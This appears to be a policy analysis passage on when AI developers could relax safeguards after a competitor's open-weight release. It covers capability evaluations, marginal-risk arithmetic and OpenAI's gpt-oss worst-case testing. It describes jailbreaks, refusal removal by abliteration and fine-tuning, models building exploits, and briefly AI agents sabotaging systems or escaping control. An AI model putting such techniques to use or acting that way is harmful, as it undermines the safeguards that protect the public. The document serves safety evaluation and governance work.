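The figures agree fairly well for work this new, but they vary enough to matter when judging a single release. V4-Pro is five or eight months behind, depending on who measured it and on what. Epoch's general index also has wide margins of error. It scores the open model Kimi K2.6 at 151.6 (interval 148.4 to 159.3) and GPT-5.5 at 158.2 (interval 155.4 to 165.8). GPT-5.5 is probably the better model, but the intervals overlap.

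### From a lag to a threshold

OpenAI can't tell from a lag in months whether a model has crossed a threshold. For cyberattacks, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating both the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

There is some evidence that K3 meets the first. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, which UK AISI and CAISI take to mean that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it access. But the simulated network has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately built-in attack route, so it's hard to call it a reasonably hardened target. K3 did poorly on exploitation, scoring zero out of 41 on ExploitBench, although that benchmark covers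 just one piece of software.

GLM-5.3 is a better candidate. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the model had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. A victim would only have had to click once. Firefox is a real and widely used target, so this is much closer to what OpenAI's threshold describes. But a published fix shows an attacker where to look, which makes the job easier than finding an unknown flaw. OpenAI would still want a test of whether the model can find such flaws itself before calling the ability confirmed.

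One shortcut is to compare the outside model with one of OpenAI's own models that it has already classed as High. If the outside model matches it on the same tests, it presumably belongs in that class too. AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 performs about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex is the kind of evidence needed. But the shortcut works only if OpenAI applied the original label because it had measured the ability. If OpenAI applied the label because it couldn't rule the ability out, a match shows only that it can't rule the ability out for the outside model either, which falls short of rigorous confirmation.

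An assessment of an outside release can overstate or understate the model's abilities. Developers tend to overstate their own models' abilities, and may have trained on the public benchmarks they report. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on a private benchmark that CAISI built, the model scored significantly below Opus 4.6. Zhipu published no cyber or safeguard results, so OpenAI couldn't have relied on Zhipu's claims about either. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

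Other mistakes make open models look weaker than they are. Outside hosting companies sometimes run them badly, as the LessWrong analysis also notes. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Zhipu's published scores. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Results also depend heavily on the token budget. Lyptus found that with two million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), GPT-5.3-Codex could handle tasks that take a human about 3.1 hours. With ten million, it could handle tasks that take 10.5 hours.

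OpenAI may drop its safeguards for no reason if it overestimates a competitor's model, whereas underestimating the model means keeping them for longer than section 4.3 requires. This is a reason to use private benchmarks and tests that OpenAI didn't design alone, and to require a clear margin above the threshold.

The institutes can't determine for OpenAI whether a release meets the trigger, because they choose their own models and tests and don't apply OpenAI's thresholds. Official coverage also has gaps. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported in August 2026 that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk seemed to leave out open ones. OpenAI would have to make the final judgement itself, using other people's measurements.

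### Why biology is harder

OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons depends on how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021, so a tester would ideally watch novices work in a laboratory with and without the model.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use the internet with AI tools blocked, a decent approximation of the 2021 baseline. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants had to work out for themselves how to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a stand-in virus, which are together the core steps in building a virus from its genetic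 sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is well within what chance would produce (P = 0.759). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and the AI group progressed further through most of the procedures. The researchers later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

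This doesn't show that the models were harmless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A standard calculation, starting from the control group's 6.6% success rate, suggests that a 90% chance would require more than 400 people in each group. The trial also tested individual steps instead of one continuous project, and the researchers warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

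Computer-based studies have found very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices answered difficult biology questions and solved design problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. The samples were small, with ten people doing the written tasks and 47 the programming ones. Similarly, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in December 2025 that models exceeded its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions by up to 60%.

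These studies contradict each other less than they appear to, because the models seem to know a lot of biology but novices have trouble turning that knowledge into working experiments. In the laboratory trial, the models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and a novice had little chance of noticing. But a company could cite the second kind of study to declare the trigger met, or the first to avoid doing so. I think "rigorously confirm" should require laboratory evidence, because OpenAI's threshold is about enabling people to create weapons.

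No comparable trial of an open-weight model appears to exist. The nearest substitute is to compare open models with the closed models that Hong and colleagues used. On Epoch AI's general index, Kimi K2.6 scores slightly above GPT-5, the strongest model available in the trial, and well above Opus 4.1. An open model from 2026 might therefore help a novice at least as much as those models did, but models with similar general scores can differ greatly in biology. The trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026, by which time Anthropic had released two newer flagship models. Running the same study on an open release would involve a similar delay.

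### Comparing safeguards

The second part of the proof is much easier when the weights are public, since few protections remain effective after publication. Testing still helps because it shows how much effort an attacker would need.

CAISI sent GLM-5.2 thirty requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an openly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of thirty publicly known jailbreaks (prompts meant to keep a model from refusing). CAISI then gave it ten exploit-building tasks with no stated malicious purpose, and it refused none of them. A tester who ran only the first experiment might have concluded that GLM-5.2 had decent safeguards.

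CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. This is the main 2026 biology evaluation of an open model, but CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct. The result is therefore evidence about the model's safeguards but only weak evidence about its ability.

All these tests left the model's trained refusals in place. CAISI regards the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because anyone running the weights can remove the refusals, for instance by editing them out of the model directly ("abliteration"). In July 2026 the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point published a pilot test of how well models resist terrorist misuse, and found almost no guardrails left on abliterated models.

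Precautions that a developer takes before release are harder to see. If the developer removed dangerous material from the training data, outsiders might notice only that the model does badly on certain questions. Poor results would count against the claim that the model has the dangerous ability, provided it still did badly after testers tried to train the material back in.

Testers can send dangerous requests to a closed service and read its answers, but they can't observe how it monitors use or bans accounts. If a test account gets a dangerous answer, the developer might have no protection, or it might ban the account the next day. The likely error is to conclude that a competitor has no safeguards when it has some that outsiders can't see. OpenAI could reduce this risk by asking the competitor, though section 4.3 doesn't require it to. For a model that is only rumoured, OpenAI would have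 to rely on the developer's published policies or on leaks, and neither would show what protections the company actually applies.

Even with good tests, deciding whether a release meets the trigger takes some judgement. Security professionals have legitimate reasons to build exploits, so a developer that allows it may have made a defensible choice. The standard in section 4.3 is also the safeguards that OpenAI has "committed to", which outsiders know only in outline, so only OpenAI can make the full comparison.

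### Showing that the release raised the risk

Publishing a dangerous model increases risk only if people who would misuse it can run it and it lets them do something they couldn't do before. Cost is a weak barrier, since AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Size is a bigger obstacle, since Kimi K3's weights alone take up about 1.56 terabytes (Callahan, 2026, *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'*).

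Establishing what attackers could do before the release is harder. When UK AISI and CAISI tested K3, four closed models available to the public had already completed The Last Ones, some of them much more reliably. K3 added a weaker version of the same ability that nobody could monitor or withdraw. How much this helps attackers depends on how well the closed services were stopping them, and there is reason to doubt that they were doing so effectively. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards.

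Open models also help defenders. The Next Web reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's model broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. He is probably right about hospitals, but neither argument shows whether a particular release does more to help attackers or defenders.

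Real incidents would be better evidence, but they are hard to attribute. An attacker who runs a downloaded model leaves no record with its developer, and investigators may not be able to tell which model wrote a piece of malicious code. A few months without reported attacks after a release would therefore prove little, as would a wave of attacks that no one could trace to the model. Even if they were traced, ordinary cybercrimes might fall well short of what OpenAI counts as severe harm.

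If another company has built a dangerous model and kept it internal, the risk comes from theft, insiders, or the model itself misbehaving. Outsiders would probably see nothing until something went wrong. In practice, OpenAI could rigorously confirm such a case only if the developer let independent evaluators in, and a developer careless enough to meet the trigger seems unlikely to do that.

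## Calculating how much risk weaker safeguards would add

Even after OpenAI confirms that another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, section 4.3 lets it weaken its own only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI has published no method for making that judgement. It needs to estimate marginal risk, which is the risk that one model or decision adds to what would exist without it. Absolute risk is the whole risk a system poses, whatever other systems exist. The two can differ greatly. If ten downloadable models already help criminals attack hospitals, an eleventh may add almost no risk, even though the hospitals remain in serious danger.

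### An idea from the debate over open models

The idea entered AI policy mostly through an argument about open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (February 2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues asked how much these models add to the risk of deliberate misuse, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. An open model adds very little risk by repeating facts about a pathogen that are already on Wikipedia.

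Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for estimating how much risk open models add. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, estimates the risk that existed without open models, and lists the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of seven earlier studies, on threats such as phishing and biological weapons, had left out part of this analysis.

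They also applied the steps to two threats. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these much easier to produce and nobody could block them at the source. The judgement about vulnerabilities has held up poorly. They assumed, two years before Mythos, that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders.

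The US government picked up the idea almost immediately. An executive order had asked for a report on open models, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, published one in July 2024. NTIA's *Background* chapter counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

- it is greater for open-weight models than for closed ones;
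- it is greater than the risk from other technologies and less powerful AI;
- it comes from future releases, over and above the models people can already download.

Most organisations that commented on NTIA's plans supported this approach. They included Meta and Microsoft, which both added a similar comparison to their own safety frameworks seven months later. NTIA recommended against restricting open weights. It also conceded, in a passage quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), that measuring marginal risks would be "extremely difficult" even for someone who could predict perfectly what a model will be able to do. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness this way.

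All of this work assessed whether an open release adds risk to a world of closed models. Competitor-conditional clauses raise the reverse question of whether a closed developer adds much risk by dropping its safeguards once the open model is out. NTIA foresaw this kind of argument and warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one.

### Fixed and moving baselines

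Marginal risk depends on the baseline it is measured against. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), lists four baselines that AI companies might use: human performance, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) objects that developers use all of these and have no common baseline, whereas most mature safety-critical industries judge risk against a stable one.

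The most important question for competitor-conditional clauses is whether the baseline stays fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, which leaves out modern AI systems, from a "post-AI" one, which includes the most dangerous models already available. The pre-AI baseline is fixed at a date, while the post-AI baseline moves whenever someone releases a more dangerous model.

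Besides using the tools of 2021 as the baseline for its biology threshold, OpenAI covers a danger in its framework only if the harm is "net new", meaning that people couldn't already cause it with tools from around that year. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model can replace one of the few experts, perhaps hundreds in the world, whom a weapons team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote defines "otherwise" as having access only to the best AI models of 2023. Microsoft's baseline changes with the tools on the market, and Stelling and colleagues object that its risk assessment therefore depends on how much risk other companies tolerate.

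The choice of baseline can determine whether a model needs safeguards. For example, a would-be attacker might have a 0.2% chance of success with the tools of 2021, a 1.5% chance with the best downloadable model, and a 2% chance with a company's new model. The new model adds 1.8 percentage points over the fixed 2021 baseline, but only 0.5 over the moving baseline of the best downloadable model. If the company requires safeguards for any model that adds more than one point, the new model needs them only under the fixed baseline. The next developer can then compare its own model with the 2% one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that every model can look safe this way while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

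Still, a company can't use a fixed baseline alone to decide whether to keep a safeguard. If an equally good model is free to download, a company that compares its own with what was available in 2021 will credit its filters with preventing harm that attackers can now cause anyway. The right approach is to use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, and present conditions to estimate what dropping them would do. OpenAI's framework does roughly this. If a company uses a moving baseline for both, as Meta did in its 2025 threshold, a model can stop counting as dangerous before anyone has asked what its safeguards were achieving.

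Other industries compare new systems with existing ones, though usually to keep standards up. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to allow weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. The nearest precedent they found is in biosecurity, where people sometimes reason that one more laboratory adds little risk if several already work with the same virus. Those laboratories are under strict outside supervision, unlike most AI companies.

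Anthropic's current policy is meant to address both kinds of risk. Anthropic has to report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and to acknowledge when that risk is significant even if its own contribution to the total is small. If it decides that the industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by citing other developers' models, it must publish what it knows about their abilities and protections and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the decision needs approval from the CEO, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint directors. Anthropic judges how large a role the argument played, but this is still a better procedure than OpenAI's section 4.2, under which a competitor's model can make weak safeguards look sufficient without anyone announcing it.

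### A worked example

A simple calculation helps show what a company would have to know. The numbers below are made up because nobody has measured the real ones.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | People a year who try to use the company's model for a severe attack | 100 |
| e | Share of them whom the safeguards block | 0.9 |
| s | Share of the blocked who switch to the open model | 0.6 |
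| c | Chance of success with the company's model | 0.02 |
| o | Chance of success with the open model | 0.015 |
| z | Chance of success with neither | 0.002 |

Before the open release, the safeguards block 90 people, who each have a 0.2% chance of a successful attack in a year, for an expected 0.18 successful attacks a year. The other ten get past the safeguards and have a 2% chance each, which adds 0.20 and brings the total to 0.38.

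After the release, the ten still account for 0.20 successes. Of the 90 the company blocks, 54 switch to the open model and produce 0.81 successes, and the other 36 keep using older tools and produce 0.07. The total is 1.08, even though the company has kept every safeguard.

If the company now removes its safeguards, all 100 people can use its model, and the expected number of successes is 2.00. The removal has added 0.92. In general, removing the safeguards adds

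N × e × (c − s×o − (1−s)×z)

successes a year. The part in brackets is the difference between what a blocked person could do with the company's model and what that person can do without it.

Before the open release, the safeguards prevented 1.62 successes a year (2.00 minus 0.38). They now prevent 0.92, about 57% as many. In general, the share of their value they keep is 1 − s × (o − z)/(c − z). The fraction at the end is the share of the company model's extra help that the open model also provides, here about 72%. The safeguards lose that share of their value only for the people who switch.

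Before the open release, the company's safeguards prevented 1.62 successes. They now prevent 0.92, and the other 0.70 are the successes that the release added. In this model, the harm that an open release does through people the company had blocked always equals the value that the company's safeguards lose. A company therefore can't argue both that an open release made little difference to the world and that it made the company's own safeguards pointless.

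The result depends heavily on s and o:

| Change to the example | Successes added by removing safeguards | Share of earlier value kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 57% |
| Only 30% of blocked people switch | 1.27 | 78% |
| 90% switch | 0.57 | 35% |
| Open model much weaker (o = 0.005) | 1.46 | 90% |
| Open model as good as the company's (o = 0.02) | 0.65 | 40% |
| Everyone switches and the open model is as good | 0 | 0% |

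The safeguards are worthless only in the last row. An equally capable open model isn't enough to make them worthless, because if 40% of blocked people fail to switch to it, the safeguards keep 40% of their value.

The share of attackers that the safeguards block, e, has a different effect. If the company's filters stop 45% of attackers instead of 90%, removing them adds half as much risk, but they still prevent 57% as much risk as they did before the open release. NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter said in 2024 that experts had a limited understanding of how well different safeguards work, and left open that those on closed models might provide significant extra protection. A company whose filters work badly could truthfully report that removing them would add little risk. But that would have been just as true before the open release, and it is a reason to improve the filters.

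Whether 0.92 extra attacks is a "meaningful" increase depends on what OpenAI divides it by. It is an 85% rise over the 1.08 successful attacks expected with safeguards in place. But if attackers worldwide, most of whom never use the company's model, already cause 20 such attacks a year, the rise is under 5%. Section 4.3 refers to "overall" risk, which suggests the second comparison. For harm on the scale OpenAI calls severe, though, almost one more attack a year means thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it seems odd for this to matter less because the world was already dangerous.

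OpenAI would probably weaken its safeguards before it removed them. Cutting the share blocked from 90% to 60% would add 0.31 successes a year in the example, a third of what removing the safeguards would add. A company might well call that increase small, but two more cuts of the same size would bring the share blocked to zero.

The risk model assumes a fixed number of attackers, although unguarded access to a famous AI model might attract people who would otherwise never have tried. It also covers one known kind of attack at a time. Kapoor and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their own six steps can't account for risks nobody has thought of yet.

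### What decides whether attackers switch

Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which a company could cut its protections to a competitor's level without adding to misuse, assuming the two models are equally capable. Attackers must know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain no extra advantage from using both. The researchers consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

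The formula leaves out the third condition, which matters even when the safeguards seem to have no value because everyone the company blocks switches to an equally good open model. If people with access to both models succeed 2.5% of the time instead of 2%, because each model is good at something the other isn't, removing the safeguards still adds 0.45 successes a year. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt on how attackers can combine models. An attacker might use the stronger closed model for the hard parts of a plan and the open one for whatever the closed one would refuse.

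Testers have found that open models lag several months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, but that lag doesn't translate directly into a value for o. Kimi K3 did much better at taking over a small, weakly defended network than at building browser exploits. So o may be fairly close to c for someone who wants to break into a small firm, but close to z for someone who needs a browser exploit. In the second case, the closed models' safeguards would still have nearly all of their value. A company would have to do the calculation separately for each kind of attack.

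Small differences in per-step reliability become large differences in success rate over a long task. If one model completes each step of a 32-step attack with 98% probability and another with 95%, and neither can recover from a mistake, the first finishes about 52% of the time and the second about 19%. Real attackers can retry, which narrows the gap, but failed attempts can alert defenders.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides the people who might misuse an open model into four groups by skill and resources: ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to an AI developer's. The largest open models are hard to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues think the immediate danger comes mostly from the better-resourced groups. But a professional team can remove a model's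 refusals and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download without doing that work themselves. Tse and colleagues also conclude that a given ability should count as dangerous at a lower level in an open model than in a closed one. This conclusion is notable because Zhipu, which co-wrote the framework with Concordia AI, publishes its own models.

The added risk depends on which attackers switch to the open model, as well as how many. In the worked example, suppose 18 of the 90 blocked people are skilled, with a 6% chance of success using the company's model, and the other 72 are novices with a 1% chance. The average is still 2%. Suppose also that all of the skilled people and half of the novices switch, which is still 60% overall, and that for both groups the open model gives three-quarters of the company's model's success rate and older tools give a tenth. Removing the safeguards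 now adds 0.68 successes a year, instead of the 0.92 calculated from averages, and the safeguards have kept 42% of their value instead of 57%. A company that used only averages would overestimate how much risk its safeguards were still preventing.

After an open release, about 60% of the value that a guarded model's safeguards still have comes from stopping novices, who find it harder to switch models. Stopping novices is perhaps the most useful thing the safeguards can still do, and in biology it is close to their main purpose, because OpenAI's High threshold concerns models that help novices. Safeguards would lose their value sooner against attacks that only experts can carry out.

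Attackers don't always use the best tool available. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may not realise that a dangerous open model exists, and may try a better-known model that is less able to help them. If the company behind the better-known model drops its safeguards, those attackers get help without having to look for it. However, some careful attackers avoid closed services because those services keep records, and were using open models from the start. The company's safeguards never affected them, so they don't belong in N.

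Switching also takes time. In the first weeks after a release, few people may have a stripped version that runs on hardware they can afford, but after a year there could be dozens of such versions. If s rises from 0.2 to 0.8 over that year, the safeguards in the example go from keeping 86% of their value to keeping 42%. Section 4.3 has no waiting period, and a company that weakened its protections as soon as it had confirmed the release would do so while they were still most useful.

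**Defenders' reactions.** Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to anticipate how defences will change in response to a new danger. Defenders can download the open model too. If software companies use it to find and fix flaws, an attacker with the same model has much less to work with, while an attacker with a stronger closed model can still find the flaws that are left. In the example, if this lowers o from 0.015 to 0.005, the safeguards on the closed model recover from 57% of their earlier value to 90%. An open release can therefore make a stronger model's safeguards less useful for a while and then more useful again, at least in cybersecurity, where fixing a flaw can take days. Such a recovery is less likely in biology, because laboratories that sell DNA can screen orders more carefully, but nobody can patch the human body the way companies patch software.

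### Risks that an outside release doesn't displace

The whole calculation assumes that an attacker turned away by one company will go somewhere else, so part of the harm would happen anyway. That assumption doesn't hold for several of the risks in safety frameworks.

The clearest example of a risk that adds to those from other developers is misbehaviour by the company's own model. An AI agent that sabotages its developer's systems still does damage even if another developer's agent is doing the same thing. *Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on LessWrong, illustrates this with laboratories that alter viruses to study how dangerous they could become. If poor security gives one laboratory a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, the chance of a pandemic within a year is about 11%. A second, equally careless laboratory raises that to about 21%, which gives the first almost no reason to relax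 its own security.

The same arithmetic applies to AI developers. Suppose a company has a 0.1% chance of losing control of a model with good monitoring and a 1% chance without it, while a careless competitor has an independent 1% chance of losing control of its own model. Dropping the monitoring raises the chance that at least one of them loses control from about 1.1% to 2.0%. That increase is only 1% smaller than it would be if the competitor posed no risk. Williams and colleagues think the combined risk could be greater than the sum of the separate risks, because escaped models might interact and make each other harder to control.

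The exception is a world where the danger is already extreme. A commenter under the LessWrong post proposed three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 99.2%, and removing one developer lowers it only to 96%. That developer's marginal risk is about three percentage points, even though its own model is 80% likely to cause a disaster. The arithmetic is correct, but judging a company by marginal risk alone would allow it the most when the world is in the most danger. This is a good argument for requiring companies to publish absolute risk alongside marginal risk, as Anthropic's policy does.

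If a company's model is no better than one anybody can download, a thief gains little by stealing its weights, so the security protecting them has lost most of its purpose. Google DeepMind drew this conclusion in the September 2025 version of its framework, which Williams and colleagues quote. The framework lets the company adjust its recommended security level when a model's abilities aren't meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

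However, most open models that might trigger a competitor-conditional clause are weaker than the best closed ones, and a thief who steals a stronger model can publish it. In the worked example, this would raise the open model's success rate from 1.5% to 2% and expected attacks from 1.08 to 1.35 a year, even if the company's filters kept working perfectly. A company can strengthen weakened filters again the following week, but it can't take back stolen weights, so a mistake about security is more serious than the same mistake about filters. A company would therefore need a much clearer match between the two models before relaxing security.

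Some harms also grow with the number of people a model reaches. Williams and colleagues give the examples of bad medical advice, help with suicide attempts, and delusions that form in long conversations with a chatbot. If weaker protections caused one more serious harm for every million users, a company with 100 million users would cause 100 more, regardless of how much a competitor's model harmed its own users. The people harmed in these ways aren't looking for a dangerous model, so a company can't assume they would have found one elsewhere. Section 4.3 covers only severe harm, so it would leave out most of these cases.

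Even for misuse, the formula can miss some of the harm, because defenders have limited capacity. Kapoor and colleagues worry that AI-generated images of child abuse could overwhelm the police who investigate them. Similarly, a team that can handle ten ransomware attacks a month may cope well with the ninth but badly with the fifteenth, and once it is overloaded, each extra attack does more damage than the one before.

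One safeguard can also reduce several of these risks. Monitoring that catches a customer trying to build an exploit may also catch the company's own agent doing something it shouldn't. If OpenAI weakened its monitoring after calculating only the effect on misuse, it would accept a higher risk from its own model as well.

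## How companies have used the comparison in release decisions

Developers seldom publish how they compared a new model with those already available, but OpenAI did so in August 2025 for two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger has about 117 billion parameters and runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip, and the smaller runs on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory. The licence lets anyone use and modify the models, and OpenAI could not add protections or withdraw them after release. Other developers might one day cite these models in their own release decisions.

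### What OpenAI asked about gpt-oss

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), ordinary testing placed gpt-oss-120b below the High threshold in all three areas of OpenAI's framework. OpenAI then assessed absolute risk by asking whether an attacker could train the model further until it reached High in biology or cyberattacks. It also considered marginal risk, asking whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

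Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They gave the comparison with existing technology more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do so little once the weights are out. This is a slightly odd inference, since an irreversible decision is usually a reason to look harder at the worst case. A better argument is that the other open releases are irreversible too. A company might withdraw a competing closed model or protect it better next month, but attackers will still have DeepSeek's published weights.

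The researchers took the role of an attacker, which they assumed to be a technically skilled group with a computing budget in the millions of dollars but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without damaging its general abilities, then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks. They left out AI research because gpt-oss was not close to High there and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

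OpenAI compared the biology version of its retrained gpt-oss with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with its own closed model o3, which it had classed as below High. The o3 used for biology didn't refuse requests, so it stood in for what an attacker might get by jailbreaking the closed service. For cyberattacks, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3. In its release decision, it also relied on its finding that the retrained gpt-oss stayed below High in both areas.

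### Biology and cyber results

The table gives the main results for gpt-oss-120b after the extra training. SecureBio is a nonprofit that works on biological risks.

| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Written answers on the stages of making a biological weapon | About 20% | Above the experts, about level with the three open models |
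| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on obscure practical know-how | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two, about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below the experts, slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below the experts, clearly above the three open models |
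| Four SecureBio tests | Pathogens, molecular biology and virology | Not reported | About level with o3, 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional hacking challenges | Exploiting deliberately flawed software | Not measured | 3 points below o3 |
| Five simulated networks | Carrying out a whole attack | Not measured | 0% without help, like every model tested |

OpenAI's two accounts differ on small points. Wallace and colleagues put the retrained gpt-oss one point above o3 on tacit knowledge, while the model card ranks o3 first. The two accounts also differ on whether any model solved a simulated network when given hints. Some of these differences may be because the researchers tested a near-final version of the model and OpenAI used the released one for the card.

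The biology results support OpenAI's conclusion for most tests, but TroubleshootingBench is an exception that deserved more attention. Even the original gpt-oss, without extra training, did significantly better on it than the three open rivals. This test is also the closest to the difficulty novices had in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, where people with AI help still struggled to get experiments to work. Its questions come from 52 procedures that specialists had used themselves and that aren't available online, so the models can't have memorised the answers. However, a strong expert still beat every model, and OpenAI gave its own model more help than the others.

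OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the filtering had brought no easy gains, which is discouraging because filtering is one of the few precautions an open-weight developer can build into a model before release. The result may also mean that attackers would gain little by putting the material back.

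In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. Most failures were general, such as wasting time on long-running commands or giving up on a promising approach too early. Other methods of improving the model's performance added at most four percentage points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one working inside a live network would probably be noticed first.

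### A baseline that moved during the test

OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the process, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. It concluded that these two models were advanced enough that gpt-oss-120b did not significantly advance the state of the art.

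A favourable answer on marginal risk became easier to reach in those weeks because two other developers had published stronger models, not because gpt-oss had become safer. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it would have decided with only the older comparison. It might well have released the model anyway, since it had separately found that gpt-oss was below High.

Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could raise abilities to High or Critical without any clear jump, so developers should also consider absolute risk.

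OpenAI also acknowledges that it compared the models only on test scores, although a model might add risk by being easier to run or retrain. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger than gpt-oss-120b, which fits on one chip, so gpt-oss-120b probably put similar abilities within reach of more people. On the other hand, OpenAI didn't retrain the rival models, so it probably underestimated their abilities and overestimated how much risk gpt-oss added.

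### What outside reviewers objected to

In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the blogger thezvi gave OpenAI some credit for asking what happens when people remove a model's safety training. He thinks developers have historically ignored the problem, and that Meta and DeepSeek publish models without visibly asking that question.

OpenAI invited METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its methods. It later said the retraining took so many resources that it had asked outsiders to assess the work rather than repeat it. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent.

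METR (2025) contributed 17 of those recommendations and thinks OpenAI at least partly addressed its six most urgent. OpenAI counts nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. METR's remaining complaint was that OpenAI hadn't published clear criteria for classing a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them or the reasoning behind them.

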